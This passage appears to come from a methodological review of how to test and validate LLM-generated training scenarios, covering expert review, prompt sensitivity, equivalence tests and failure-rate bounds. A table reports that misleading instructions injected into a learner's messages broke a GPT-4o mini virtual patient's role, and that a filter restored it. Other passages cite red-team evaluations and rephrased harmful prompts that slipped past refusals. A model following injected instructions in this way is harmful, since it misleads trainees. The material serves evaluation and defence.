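Navarro and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate ten mass-casualty scenarios, with a total of 62 simulated patients, from US injury data. Two raters certified in trauma care scored them on a 100-point scale that includes learning objectives, clinical progression and debriefing. The median score was 78.5, compared with 94 for two published scenarios. The raters then asked for changes, each spending about 25 minutes on a typical scenario, and the revised versions also had a median of 94.

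This is good evidence that review improves a draft, but weaker evidence that the revised scenarios are as good as published ones, because there were only two published scenarios and the raters apparently rescored scenarios they had helped to revise. The scale also doesn't measure the accuracy of triage (deciding whom to treat first), which is central to a mass-casualty exercise.

*Large language model-generated versus teacher-written objective structured clinical examination stations* (Szychowiak, Wong-So and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison. In this kind of examination, medical students move between stations and perform a task at each, often with an actor, while an examiner fills in a checklist. GPT-4o wrote five stations and a teacher wrote five with the same learning objectives. Seven trained assessors rated them all without knowing who or what had written each one. A majority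 considered all five of the teacher's stations ready to use, but only one of GPT-4o's. The main faults were inaccuracies and checklists that didn't match the learning objectives.

Whether a station is approved can also depend on who reviews it. The four generated stations that the majority rejected still received 9 of 28 possible approvals. If a school had asked only one of these assessors, picked at random, those stations would have had an average 32% chance of reaching students.

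The generated station that passed didn't meet the teacher's brief. The teacher had asked for a station with an actor playing a patient, but in all three attempts GPT-4o wrote one with a health professional instead. Five of the seven assessors still approved it, one more than approved the teacher's version. They were judging whether students could use the station, and it may well have been a good one. A hospital reviewer who doesn't have the list of fixed requirements could similarly approve a realistic exercise with no diversion decision.

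Specialist knowledge matters too. Farrag, El-Zeiny and Ali (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for pharmacotherapy simulations*, had pharmacy students work through cases of acute or chronic myeloid leukaemia. One of four models generated and ran each session from a shared prompt template, and three experts reviewed the transcripts. Only 53 of the 103 sessions passed in every domain. About 82% passed on clinical reasoning and 83% on teaching design, but 58% passed on clinical accuracy and safety. Some sessions combined drugs that patients shouldn't take together, and nine cited invented evidence, including false results for a real drug trial. The template included an instruction not to mix the two diseases with related ones, but the experts found such mixing in four of the 50 acute cases.

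The three experts agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83. However, they had helped develop the prompt and the scoring rules, and they knew which model had produced each session, so outside reviewers might agree less.

### Three ways of setting up the same model

Reviewers can also help compare prompts. In *AI-Driven Objective Structured Clinical Examination Generation in Digital Health Education*, Zouakia, Logak and colleagues (2026) came close to a sensitivity test of a scenario generator. They used each of three configurations of GPT-4o to generate one station on each of eight digital health topics, such as cybersecurity.

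The standard configuration used a short prompt and a 67-page guide to writing stations. The personalised one added a reference book on digital health and ran on a paid, customisable version of ChatGPT. The simulated-agents configuration also used the book but replaced the guide with a long prompt that took the model through a series of roles, each responsible for one part of the station. One assessor checked the format, and two experts who didn't know the configurations rated the content.

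| Result | Standard | Personalised | Simulated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main learning domain comes from the official list | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Actor's script includes the patient's symptoms | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Ratings of "usable" without major revision | 9 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Average accuracy, out of 5 | 4.10 | 4.01 | 4.47 |
| Average originality, out of 5 | 4.06 | 3.88 | 3.50 |

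Each topic was run only once, so the results don't show how much a particular station would change in a second run. But the eight topics serve as repeats for the overall comparison, and a split of 8 to 0 is very unlikely to occur by chance. The cause is harder to identify because the prompt, the documents and sometimes the product changed together. Zouakia and colleagues suspect that the extra book made it harder for the personalised version to prioritise the formatting instructions.

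The standard and personalised configurations both got 9 out of 16 in the experts' usability ratings, although one always took its learning domain from the official list and the other never did. The yes-or-no format check detected that difference. The difference may not matter much for teaching, but a hospital that relied on overall ratings could miss a similar change in a fixed requirement.

The lower originality score for the simulated agents could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, the most usable configuration may also give students the least variety.

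### What a reviewer cannot see in one scenario

Some faults are visible only across a set of cases. In the leukaemia study, all 50 patients with the acute disease were between 42 and 47 years old and had the same symptoms, although the disease is most common in older people. All 53 patients with the chronic disease were in its early phase, so no student met a patient whose disease had progressed. A reviewer would have no reason to reject a single case of a 45-year-old with acute leukaemia.

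Suppose a teacher wants a tenth of the chronic cases to be in a later phase. If the generator wrote them at that rate, the chance of seeing none in 53 would be about 0.4%, so their absence from the full set is strong evidence of a gap. A reviewer who read only five cases would have a 59% chance of seeing none even if the generator wrote them at the intended rate. To find the gap, someone has to record the phase of every case and count. Farrag and colleagues tested only one prompt template, so the narrow range of phases may come from its wording, the models or both.

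Approval of one kind of scenario may also be a poor guide to another. DeepSeek passed in 11 of 13 sessions on the chronic disease but in only 1 of 10 on the acute one. A teacher who had reviewed several of its chronic cases might reasonably have expected its acute cases to be just as reliable.

A model update creates a similar problem over time. Farrag and colleagues warn that the commercial products they used may change and recommend repeating the evaluation later, but they haven't tested the effect of an update. Suppose the hospital's lawyers have approved so many exercises that they now read only ten a year. If an update raises the share of exercises that misstate the reporting duty from 2% to 10%, there is a 35% chance that the ten they read contain no such error. Finding one wouldn't prove that anything had changed, because at least one would have turned up in 18% of years before the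 update.

If the lawyers read every exercise, they would have a chance to correct each error, whatever caused it. They could still overlook a change in free attributes, such as a shift from varied attacks to nearly all phishing, unless they compared the exercises with those from before the update.

### Scenarios that nobody reads first

If the generator writes the scenario while the trainee is using it, an expert can approve and try out the prompt but can't read what each trainee will see.

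Scherr, Spina and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Evaluation Metric and Quantified Performance of ChatGPT-4 Patient Management Simulations*, ran the same asthma simulation 360 times with a fixed prompt. They gave correct treatments in half the runs and added an unnecessary antibiotic in the other half. The medical content was accurate every time. The prompt also told the model not to reveal the right answers until the end, and the model held back its feedback in 87% of the runs with correct treatment but only 24% of the runs with the antibiotic.

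Suppose an expert tries the prompt three times and treats the patient correctly each time. The model has about a 66% chance of holding back its feedback in all three runs. The expert then approves the prompt, but students who make the mistake usually get feedback too early. A few runs with deliberate mistakes would help more than additional correct runs by the same expert.

Medical accuracy was perfect here but poor in the leukaemia study, probably in part because asthma attacks have simple, well-known treatment rules. Scherr and colleagues warn against generalising to more complex cases. Their sessions date from early 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

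In *Robustness of a Large Language Model (LLM)–Based Virtual Patient for Japanese History-Taking*, Harada (2026) tested a model acting inside a scenario. GPT-4o mini played patients from five cases and answered a fixed series of ten questions. Harada kept the cases unchanged but altered the messages in several ways, running 100 interviews per condition. Case fidelity, scored from 0 to 1, combined the share of expected details that the patient gave with the share of given details that were correct.

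| Condition | Case fidelity | Expected details given at the right question | Leaks of withheld facts per interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 0.947 | 94.6% | 0.60 |
| Typos and similar errors | 0.941 | 82.3% | 0.64 |
| Misleading instructions in the learner's message | 0.098 | 7.7% | 0.03 |
| The same, with a filter | 0.945 | 94.2% | 0.61 |
| Misleading instructions in accompanying text | 0.946 | 95.2% | 0.60 |

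An expert could have read and approved all five case descriptions without discovering these failures. Typos barely changed the overall fidelity score, but the patient gave fewer details when asked the questions meant to elicit them. This matters in an interview exercise because students are learning which questions to ask.

The leaks are more worrying because they happened with ordinary questions too. The patient was supposed to withhold facts such as the diagnosis or test results until the student had earned them. An average of 0.60 leaks could mean that every case leaks in some interviews, or that three of the five cases always leak once and the other two never do. A teacher could fix the second problem by rewriting those three cases. Leaks fell almost to zero in the worst condition, probably because the patient gave hardly any case information, so a test that counted only leaks would have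 rated that condition the safest.

Some expert reviews already include a small prompt test. In *Assessing ChatGPT's Capability as a New Age Standardized Patient*, six faculty members held practice interviews with a simulated patient, checked whether it stayed in role and followed the case, and refined the prompt before students used it. These interviews don't provide an estimate of how often the final prompt fails.

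Hans and colleagues don't require approval for the section in which their military generator describes how units will move and attack, provided that the information it receives is correct. As a demonstration, they print one generated version of this section beside an expert's. In the expert's version, the leading division must cross a water obstacle before it can seize its objectives, but the generated version never mentions the crossing. The omission may have a harmless cause, but the researchers report no ratings, repeated runs or trainee results that would show whether it does. If the instructors want officers to practise the crossing, somebody needs to check this section too.

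### When a teacher edits every scenario

A teacher who writes a few scenarios a year and edits each one can reasonably skip much of this testing. Maaz and colleagues gave three older models a vague request for the history of someone with a headache. One model invented a patient, another listed types of headache, and the third outlined the questions a doctor should ask. A teacher would notice the problem immediately and ask again.

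When the researchers asked the three models for a script about a 30-year-old man with a four-hour headache, each model described the pain differently. It was dull and mostly on the right in one script, throbbing in the middle of the forehead in another, and throbbing behind the right eye in the third. These details could point students towards different diagnoses, but a teacher who wants a particular diagnosis can change them. In the first version of the Novara tool, Barra and colleagues let educators revise each section as the tool wrote it, so they could correct an early mistake before it affected the rest.

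Careful work on a prompt also takes time that a small user may never recover. Szychowiak and colleagues' prompt was 3,000 words long and took 24 hours to develop. Producing a station with it took a median of 29 minutes less than writing one by hand. At that rate, the school would have to produce about 50 stations to recover the 24 hours, and more if the stations needed major revisions.

The hospital that runs one exercise a year is in a similar position. Its planners can choose the attack route themselves and keep a list of those they have used, so it hardly matters if the generator produces phishing scenarios more often than others.

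This argument is weaker when many people use the same generator separately. Suppose 50 teachers each take one leukaemia case, correct the treatment and leave the patient's age unchanged. Each case may be sound, but most of the patients their students see will still be in their forties. The teachers can miss this pattern even if they all review their own case well, because nobody has looked at all 50 cases together.

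Editing every scenario is also impractical for a developer who trains an AI system on thousands of them. At the rate in the mass-casualty study, two reviewers would spend over 800 hours on 1,000 scenarios.

### Satisfaction, expert ratings and learning

Trainees' opinions are a poor substitute for expert review. In the leukaemia study, students rated the realism of sessions with unsafe or inaccurate content at 2.86 out of 5, compared with 3.15 for sessions that passed. Students whose sessions failed on clinical reasoning reported slightly more confidence than those whose sessions passed (3.47 compared with 3.11). Neither difference was statistically significant, so the ratings give no reason to think that students would have noticed the errors, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate link between satisfaction and quality.

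Bantidos and colleagues randomly assigned 131 medical students to either a heart case written by GPT-5 under expert review or one written by clinicians. The students didn't know that a model had written one of the cases. They rated the GPT-5 case more realistic (4.11 vs. 3.81 out of 5) and less mentally demanding (3.03 vs. 3.67). A less demanding case may be clearer, or it may make students think less. The groups' ratings of their own learning differed only slightly. Since there was only one case of each kind, the differences may come from the patients' stories rather than from who wrote them.

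Researchers measure learning much less often than user experience. *Embracing the Future of Medical Education With Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patients*, a review of 23 studies, found that all assessed user experience but only five assessed learning outcomes. A review of dental education, *AI-enabled language technologies for language-mediated learning and clinical communication*, found that its sources mainly measured satisfaction, confidence and ease of use, and that none followed learners from practice with an AI to work with real patients.

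*Large language models improve clinical decision making of medical students* (Brügge, Ricchizzi and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a trial of two prompts. Twenty-one students interviewed the same four simulated patients, played by ChatGPT 3.5. For one group, the prompt also included an instruction to give feedback after each interview. Two raters who didn't know which group each student was in scored the students' clinical reasoning from the transcripts. The average score rose from 3.28 to 3.60 out of 5 in the feedback group and fell from 3.21 to 3.02 in the other.

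The difference was only just statistically significant. The feedback covered the same eight criteria that the raters used, so the students in that group had learned what the raters were looking for. More importantly for prompt testing, the extra instructions added feedback but left the description of the patient unchanged. The trial therefore shows that what a prompt asks for can affect performance, but it doesn't test whether rewording the same request would.

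Other trials compare forms of teaching. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) randomly assigned more than 90 novice counsellors to practise with simulated patients, with or without AI feedback. *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026) compared guided practice using several AI agents with more conventional practice, and used students' examination performance as the main outcome. A limited search found no trial that gave people scenarios generated from different wordings of the same brief and measured what they learned.

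A trial to test whether prompt wording affects learners' examination scores would have to be large. If the wording changed scores by 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need about 390 learners in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to generate many exercises from each wording to separate its effect from chance differences between runs.

Average test scores could also hide a serious fault. Suppose 390 managers train on exercises from wording A, of which 2% misstate the reporting duty, and another 390 train on exercises from wording B, of which 10% do. About 8 managers in the first group and 39 in the second would practise with the wrong duty. Even if each of those managers scored one standard deviation lower on a test written by the hospital's lawyers, the group averages would differ by only 0.08 standard deviations, and the trial would probably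 not detect the difference.

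## What test results would justify relying on a generator

Expert review and learner results leave gaps, so the hospital has to rely partly on tests of the generator. It should decide what results would be good enough before it runs the tests, because a tester who has already seen the results can usually find a threshold that the generator passes.

### Five criteria for the hospital

The hospital could require all of the following. Several of the methods come from published work, but the combination and the numbers are a proposal for this example.

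| Criterion | The hospital's rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on failures | With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of exercises break a fixed requirement | Published method, proposed number |
| Margin for free attributes | A new wording or model shifts the share of phishing attacks by less than 10 percentage points | Published method, proposed use and number |
| Floor on diversity | Any 40 exercises include at least four ways in, and no way in accounts for more than half | Proposal |
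| Limit on wording variance | The average number of disabled systems has a standard deviation of at most 3 between wordings | Published measure, proposed limit |
| Link to the trainee | Evidence that the scores predict what the managers learn | Principle from medicine, proposed use |

The ceiling on failures has the strongest support. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) studied tests in which people try to make a model produce harmful output. Kaur argues that testers who find no failures should publish the highest failure rate that is still plausible, since a count of zero means little without the number of runs. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) does this for false alarms in an AI evaluation method. The method raised none on 20 components, but its false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 13.9%. It passed because that was below the 20% tolerance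 the researchers had set beforehand.

*Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) tested whether small models are reliable enough for narrow steps in an AI agent's work. The researchers fixed a pass threshold for each task, then applied the same rule to the original prompt and three paraphrases. On one task, rewording changed a model's score by at most 0.054, and the closest model reached 0.648 against a threshold of 0.656, so a fifth wording could have raised that model's score enough to pass. For tasks where rewording changed scores more, the researchers say that anyone deploying a model must certify it across prompt variants.

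The limit on wording variance is an absolute number because a percentage can mislead. If the runs' variance in the earlier example rose from 16 to 96, wording's share of the total would fall from 20% to 4%, even though the wordings differed as much as before.

The limit should also apply to the upper end of the estimate's uncertainty range. With five wordings and ten runs of each, if the estimated standard deviation is 2 systems, the true value could plausibly be as high as about 5.5, so the generator fails. With 30 wordings, the upper end drops to about 2.8 and the generator passes.

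Without a floor on diversity, a generator that wrote the same phishing exercise every time could pass all the other tests.

On whether test results predict what trainees learn, Kaur points to medicine, where a substitute measure counts as evidence only if it predicts the outcome that matters in the patients concerned. The pass rate for the reporting duty is a plausible substitute, because managers who practise with a wrong deadline may remember it. The number of disabled systems may have no connection with learning. The hospital could easily check both measures by asking managers, a week after the exercise, whom they would notify and by when.

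### What official guidance asks for

The main official guidance doesn't set numerical thresholds for relying on a generator. The voluntary generative AI profile from NIST, the US standards institute, names prompt sensitivity as one reason benchmark results may not match real use. It recommends evaluations in proportion to the risk and warns against extrapolating from narrow or anecdotal tests. It also says the remaining risk shouldn't exceed the organisation's tolerance, but it doesn't set that tolerance.

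Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It also requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy (European Commission, *Article 15*). It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness, but sets no figure. A generator of hospital exercises may well not count as high-risk.

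In a pilot study, NIST (2025) tried to measure robustness, meaning how well applications keep up their performance in varied circumstances. It scored them from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. A travel planner scored 2.88 and a meal planner 6.30. These scores can't serve as pass marks, because NIST warns against comparing them across applications and is still working on how to measure their uncertainty.

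Other guidance covers how to run evaluations and analyse the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, whose draft was open for comment until March 2026, says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". NIST's *New Report* presents statistical models for benchmark results, partly because common ways of reporting them can misstate their uncertainty. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope.

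The general quality standard ISO 9000, which NIST quotes, defines validation as confirming with objective evidence that something meets the requirements of its intended use. That definition suits a scenario generator, but the user has to write the requirements. Simulation also has its own validation standards, so builders of military or driving scenarios should check the one for their simulator, which may set stricter limits.

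### Scaling the criteria to the stakes

The maximum acceptable failure rate depends on how exercises are reviewed after the generator writes them. Suppose the hospital wants fewer than 1% of the exercises that reach its managers to misstate the reporting duty. If lawyers read every exercise and catch and discard 80% of those with this error, the generator can have a failure rate of up to 4.8%. If nobody reviews the exercises, the generator's failure rate must be below 1%.

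| Use | Highest acceptable failure rate | Independent runs needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers review every exercise and catch 80% of errors | 4.8% | 61 |
| The generator writes injects during the exercise | 1% | 299 |
| A developer trains an AI adviser on 10,000 unreviewed exercises | 0.1% | 2,995 |

The lawyers' 80% is an assumption, and the hospital would have to check it by planting errors. The developer's stricter limit still allows about ten faulty exercises in the training set. At that scale, running an automatic check on every exercise may be better than continuing to enlarge the test. A teacher who edits every scenario can usually skip the test.

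Kaur offers a more formal way to match the evidence to the stakes. Suppose the hospital starts out thinking that failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. Each run without a failure slightly favours the lower rate. After *n* such runs, the odds of the higher rate against the lower one are

$$\left(\frac{1-0.01}{1-0.005}\right)^{n}$$

If relying on a bad generator would be *L* times as bad for the hospital as an unnecessary delay, the hospital should wait until the odds that the generator is bad fall to 1/*L*. After 300 clean runs the odds are 0.22, which is low enough if *L* is at most about 4.5. If *L* is 100, the hospital needs 915 clean runs, or 9,204 if the failure rates are ten times lower.

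### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A small test can miss a large difference, yet testers often call a model robust because rewording a prompt produced no statistically significant change. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how chat models adapt to a user's state, raters found safety failures in 6 of 72 cases with an added method and in 1 of 72 without it. The difference was not significant (p = 0.116), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 percentage points fewer failures with the method to 15.7 more, so the method could be harmless or quite harmful. *PresenceBench* treats the result as a hypothesis for further work.

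An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the person who claims that two wordings give the same result. The tester first chooses a margin Δ, the smallest difference that would matter. For wordings A and B with true averages $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the test starts from the assumption that the difference is at least that large:

$$H_0: |\mu_A-\mu_B| \ge \Delta \qquad\qquad H_1: |\mu_A-\mu_B| < \Delta$$

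The usual method uses two one-sided tests. One checks that the difference is greater than −Δ, and the other checks that it is less than +Δ. The wordings pass only if both tests succeed. With each test at the 5% level, this is equivalent to requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −Δ and +Δ.

Suppose the hospital generates 100 exercises from each of two wordings, and the attackers get in through phishing in 55 and 52 of them. The difference is not significant on an ordinary test. But its 90% interval runs from about −9 to +15 points, which extends past the hospital's 10-point margin, so the wordings fail. With 600 exercises from each wording and the same percentages, the interval would be about −2 to +8 points, and the wordings would pass.

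Two systems can count as equivalent even when a test detects a difference between them. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of two AI systems on a five-point scale, with an equivalence margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference was 0.002 to 0.229. It excludes zero, so one system probably was slightly better, but the whole interval is inside the margin, so the systems still counted as equivalent.

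The conclusion of an equivalence test therefore depends on the margin. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), five of ten pairs of models were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on the researchers' error measure, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justified its margin of 3 points out of 100 by noting that human raters usually disagree by more than that. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 percentage points because the gaps it considered important were 30 to 48 points, and also reported results for 3 and 7. To set its margin, the hospital could ask its exercise planners how large a change in the share of phishing attacks would make them redesign the programme.

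A team testing a generator should choose its equivalence margin before seeing the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest margin that each of its results would have passed, but states that these figures only rule out larger effects and don't establish equivalence. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops special methods for choosing a margin late, but fixing it beforehand is simpler.

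Equivalence tests also need a lot of data. Even if two wordings each produced phishing attacks exactly half the time, the hospital would need about 430 exercises from each wording for an 80% chance of passing with a 10-point margin, or about 110 with a 20-point margin.

### Thirty wordings and no failures

Suppose the hospital collects 30 wordings of its ransomware brief and runs each ten times. Lawyers read all 300 exercises and find that every one states the reporting duty correctly. If the runs are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

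$$(1-p)^{n}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 runs, the bound is about 3/300, or 1%. The generator just meets the hospital's ceiling.

But ten runs of one wording may not be independent. If a wording confuses the model, several of its runs will probably fail, so ten runs of one wording reveal less than single runs of ten wordings. The design effect measures the loss of information. With *m* runs per wording and a correlation ρ between runs of the same wording, it is

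$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1 + 9\times 0.2 = 2.8$$

if the correlation is 0.2. The 300 runs are then worth about 300/2.8 = 107 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 3/107, or 2.8%. The generator no longer meets the 1% ceiling.

This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model instead. That model gives each wording its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With a correlation of 0.2, the bound is about 1.8%, so the simpler calculation is more conservative here. Both bounds are above the ceiling.

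The larger problem is that the hospital can't estimate the correlation from a test that produced no failures. It has to assume a value, ideally one based on tests of similar generators. *ClawsBench* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.48 between repeated attempts at the same office task by AI agents. Different tasks vary more than different wordings of one brief, so the hospital's correlation is probably lower, but 0.2 isn't a safe upper limit.

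| Assumption about the 300 runs | Failure rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| All independent | 1.0% |
| Correlation of 0.2, beta-binomial model | 1.8% |
| Correlation of 0.2, design effect | 2.8% |
| Correlation of 0.48, design effect | about 5% |
| Each wording always fails or never fails | 9.5% |

The last row comes from treating the test as 30 trials instead of 300. If the 30 wordings are a random sample and none is faulty, up to about 9.5% of all such wordings could still be faulty. Running the same 30 wordings more times can't lower that figure.

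Passing ten runs doesn't prove that a wording is sound, because a wording that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of passing all ten. The test therefore can't rule out that up to about 15% of wordings fail that often.

The hospital would get a tighter bound from the same effort if it used more wordings. With 150 wordings and two runs of each, the design effect is 1.2 and the bound is about 1.2%. It would need 180 wordings with two runs of each to bring the bound down to 1%.

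Failures that the checking misses raise the bound further. If the hospital used an LLM judge that caught only 80% of wrong deadlines, it would have to divide the bound by 0.8, which turns 2.8% into 3.5%. The judge may also flag correct deadlines as wrong. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, looked for harmful requests that a model refused in one form and answered in another. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 such cases, but people confirmed only 19. A person should therefore check every flagged failure before the hospital rejects a generator.

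A rule that allows no failures will also reject many good generators. If the true failure rate were 0.5%, half the 1% ceiling, the generator would complete 300 independent runs without a failure only 22% of the time. A test of about 475 independent runs could allow one failure and still give an upper bound of 1%. The hospital has to choose the number of runs and allowed failures in advance. If it started with 300 runs and kept adding more after each failure until the result looked acceptable, the 95% confidence level would no longer be valid.

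### Prompts that nobody tested

All these calculations treat the tested wordings as a random sample of the ones people will use later, which they rarely are. Suppose all 30 wordings are in English and half of next year's planners write in Spanish. The generator could pass every test and still get half of next year's exercises wrong. Kaur proves that a test without failures puts no limit on the failure rate for other kinds of prompt, unless something links them to the tested ones. The Alan Turing Institute's *Prompt Sensitivity Analysis* warns that results cover only the variations tested and depend on the prompts that testers start from.

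Good studies limit their claims to the rewordings they tested. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) rephrased 262 questions about difficult decisions and found no reliable change in four models' choices. It concludes that the models were robust to those rewrites but not necessarily to others.

The most direct reply is to sample real prompts. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots. On a scale based on shared words, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. Paraphrases that a model writes from a single brief could be just as unrepresentative of what planners type.

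A hospital that runs one exercise a year won't have 30 old prompts to draw on. If five planners write six each, the test will mostly cover those five planners' habits. Even if none of them writes a faulty wording, up to 45% of all planners could. Several hospitals could pool their prompts to get a broader sample.

Real prompts also change over time. Suppose 95% of next year's prompts resemble the sample and the other 5% are of some new kind. With a bound of 2.8% for the familiar prompts, and if every new one failed, the overall failure rate could be as high as

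$$0.95\times 2.8\% + 5\% \approx 7.7\%$$

Most of that comes from the unfamiliar prompts, so a larger test of familiar ones would barely help.

Locking the template removes most of the problem. Planners fill in only the slots for the hospital's size, its systems and the date, so the hospital can spend all 300 runs on one template with realistic details. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of a prompt's failure rate stabilize after about 20 to 50 runs. That is enough to find a prompt that fails often, but 50 clean runs still allow a failure rate as high as 5.8%. Planners also can't ask for anything a locked template doesn't cover, so some will probably go back to an ordinary chatbot.

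**Worst-case search** deliberately looks for harmful wordings, which people can't easily spot by eye. When *Hallucination-R1* (2026) tested paraphrases of factual questions, the ones that made a small model fail were similar in length and grammatical complexity to the harmless ones.

A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, however. Kaur points out that a tester who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last, has run only one trial. How much that trial tells the hospital depends on how well the search distinguishes good generators from bad ones. If the search finds a fault in 90% of bad generators and reports one in 10% of good ones, finding nothing cuts the odds that the generator is bad by a factor of nine. If it reports a fault in 85% of good ones, the factor is only 1.5. The hospital can measure how often the search catches bad generators by building some with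 a known fault, such as using an old deadline whenever the reporting duty comes last in the prompt.

**Coverage audits** identify what a test suite leaves out. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) audited three safety benchmarks for AI agents that use tools. They turned each benchmark's cases into safety rules, added the rules to the agent's instructions, and gave it newly generated situations. The agent still acted unsafely in more than 20% of these situations. Moshood and colleagues compared the safety claims in two companies' documents with an existing set of test prompts and found a similar gap. The set covered 17 of the 29 claims that prompts could test.

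The hospital can copy this idea, although neither audit involved a scenario generator. Somebody outside the test team lists errors an exercise could contain, such as naming the wrong authority or applying the duty to an incident that doesn't trigger it. The team then checks whether its tests would catch each one.

An audit should test different briefs as well as different wordings of each brief. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) took prompts that had already made models behave wrongly, reworded each in 20 ways and sampled 100 responses to each version. On average, the rewordings caused failures almost as often as the originals. If a generator's failures cluster around certain briefs in a similar way, its success on 30 wordings of a ransomware brief is poor evidence that it will succeed on a flood brief.

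Monitoring catches some failures that the test missed. Suppose a company runs the generator for many hospitals and has experts check 100 random exercises a month. If the failure rate rises to 5%, the experts have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure that month, compared with 63% if the rate is 1%. The company should also compare new prompts with the tested ones, since a growing share of unfamiliar prompts is a warning even before any exercise fails.

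Together, these replies can support a limited claim, for example that fewer than 3% of exercises would fail for prompts like those staff sent this year. That may not be enough for a generator whose injects nobody reviews, so the hospital should also check the reporting duty in each inject automatically.

### When to test again

The hospital should retest the generator when it switches to a new model, because models can respond to the same change in opposite ways. When Chakraborty and colleagues had language models drive simulated cars, an instruction to drive aggressively made every model except Qwen drive faster. Qwen became more aggressive when the prompt included examples. The hospital should also retest if it changes the effort level, the template, the search step or the filters, or if planners from another organisation start to use the generator. If the law changes, the lawyers have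 to update their sheet before the retest, since exercises that passed before may now be wrong.

To retest after an update, the hospital can run the same wordings on the old and new versions and compare the results. For free attributes, it uses the equivalence margin. For the reporting duty, it should apply the original ceiling again, because if each version only had to be no more than one percentage point worse than the last, five updates could add five points to the failure rate.

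A new version of the LLM judge can change the scores even if the generator hasn't changed. The hospital should have the new judge rescore some of the old exercises to see whether the judge accounts for the difference. If planners adjust the template until all 30 wordings pass, those wordings no longer work as a test, and the planners need new ones.

### What to publish

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly failures clustered. According to the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, so these figures give a failure rate per prompt. Users would want the rate per response, which readers can't calculate from the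 figures.

Kaur's reporting template includes the unit of testing, the number of trials and failures, the number of runs per prompt, the correlation or an upper limit on it, and the bound with and without clustering. It also includes the evidence threshold and how far the test prompts differ from real ones. For a scenario generator, the hospital should add the brief, the fixed requirements, every wording, the full configuration with dates, and the checker's error rates. Moshood and colleagues separate untested claims from those for which testing found no counterexample, which they don't count as verified.

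The hospital's report on its 300 exercises could read:

> *We asked five planners to write six prompts each for the same ransomware brief and ran each prompt ten times. Lawyers read all 300 exercises and found no errors in the reporting duty. If the correlation between runs of the same prompt is 0.2, we are 95% confident that the failure rate for prompts like these is below about 2.8%. This misses our target of 1%, so a lawyer will continue to read every exercise. We have not tested other briefs, other languages or prompts from outside our planning team.*
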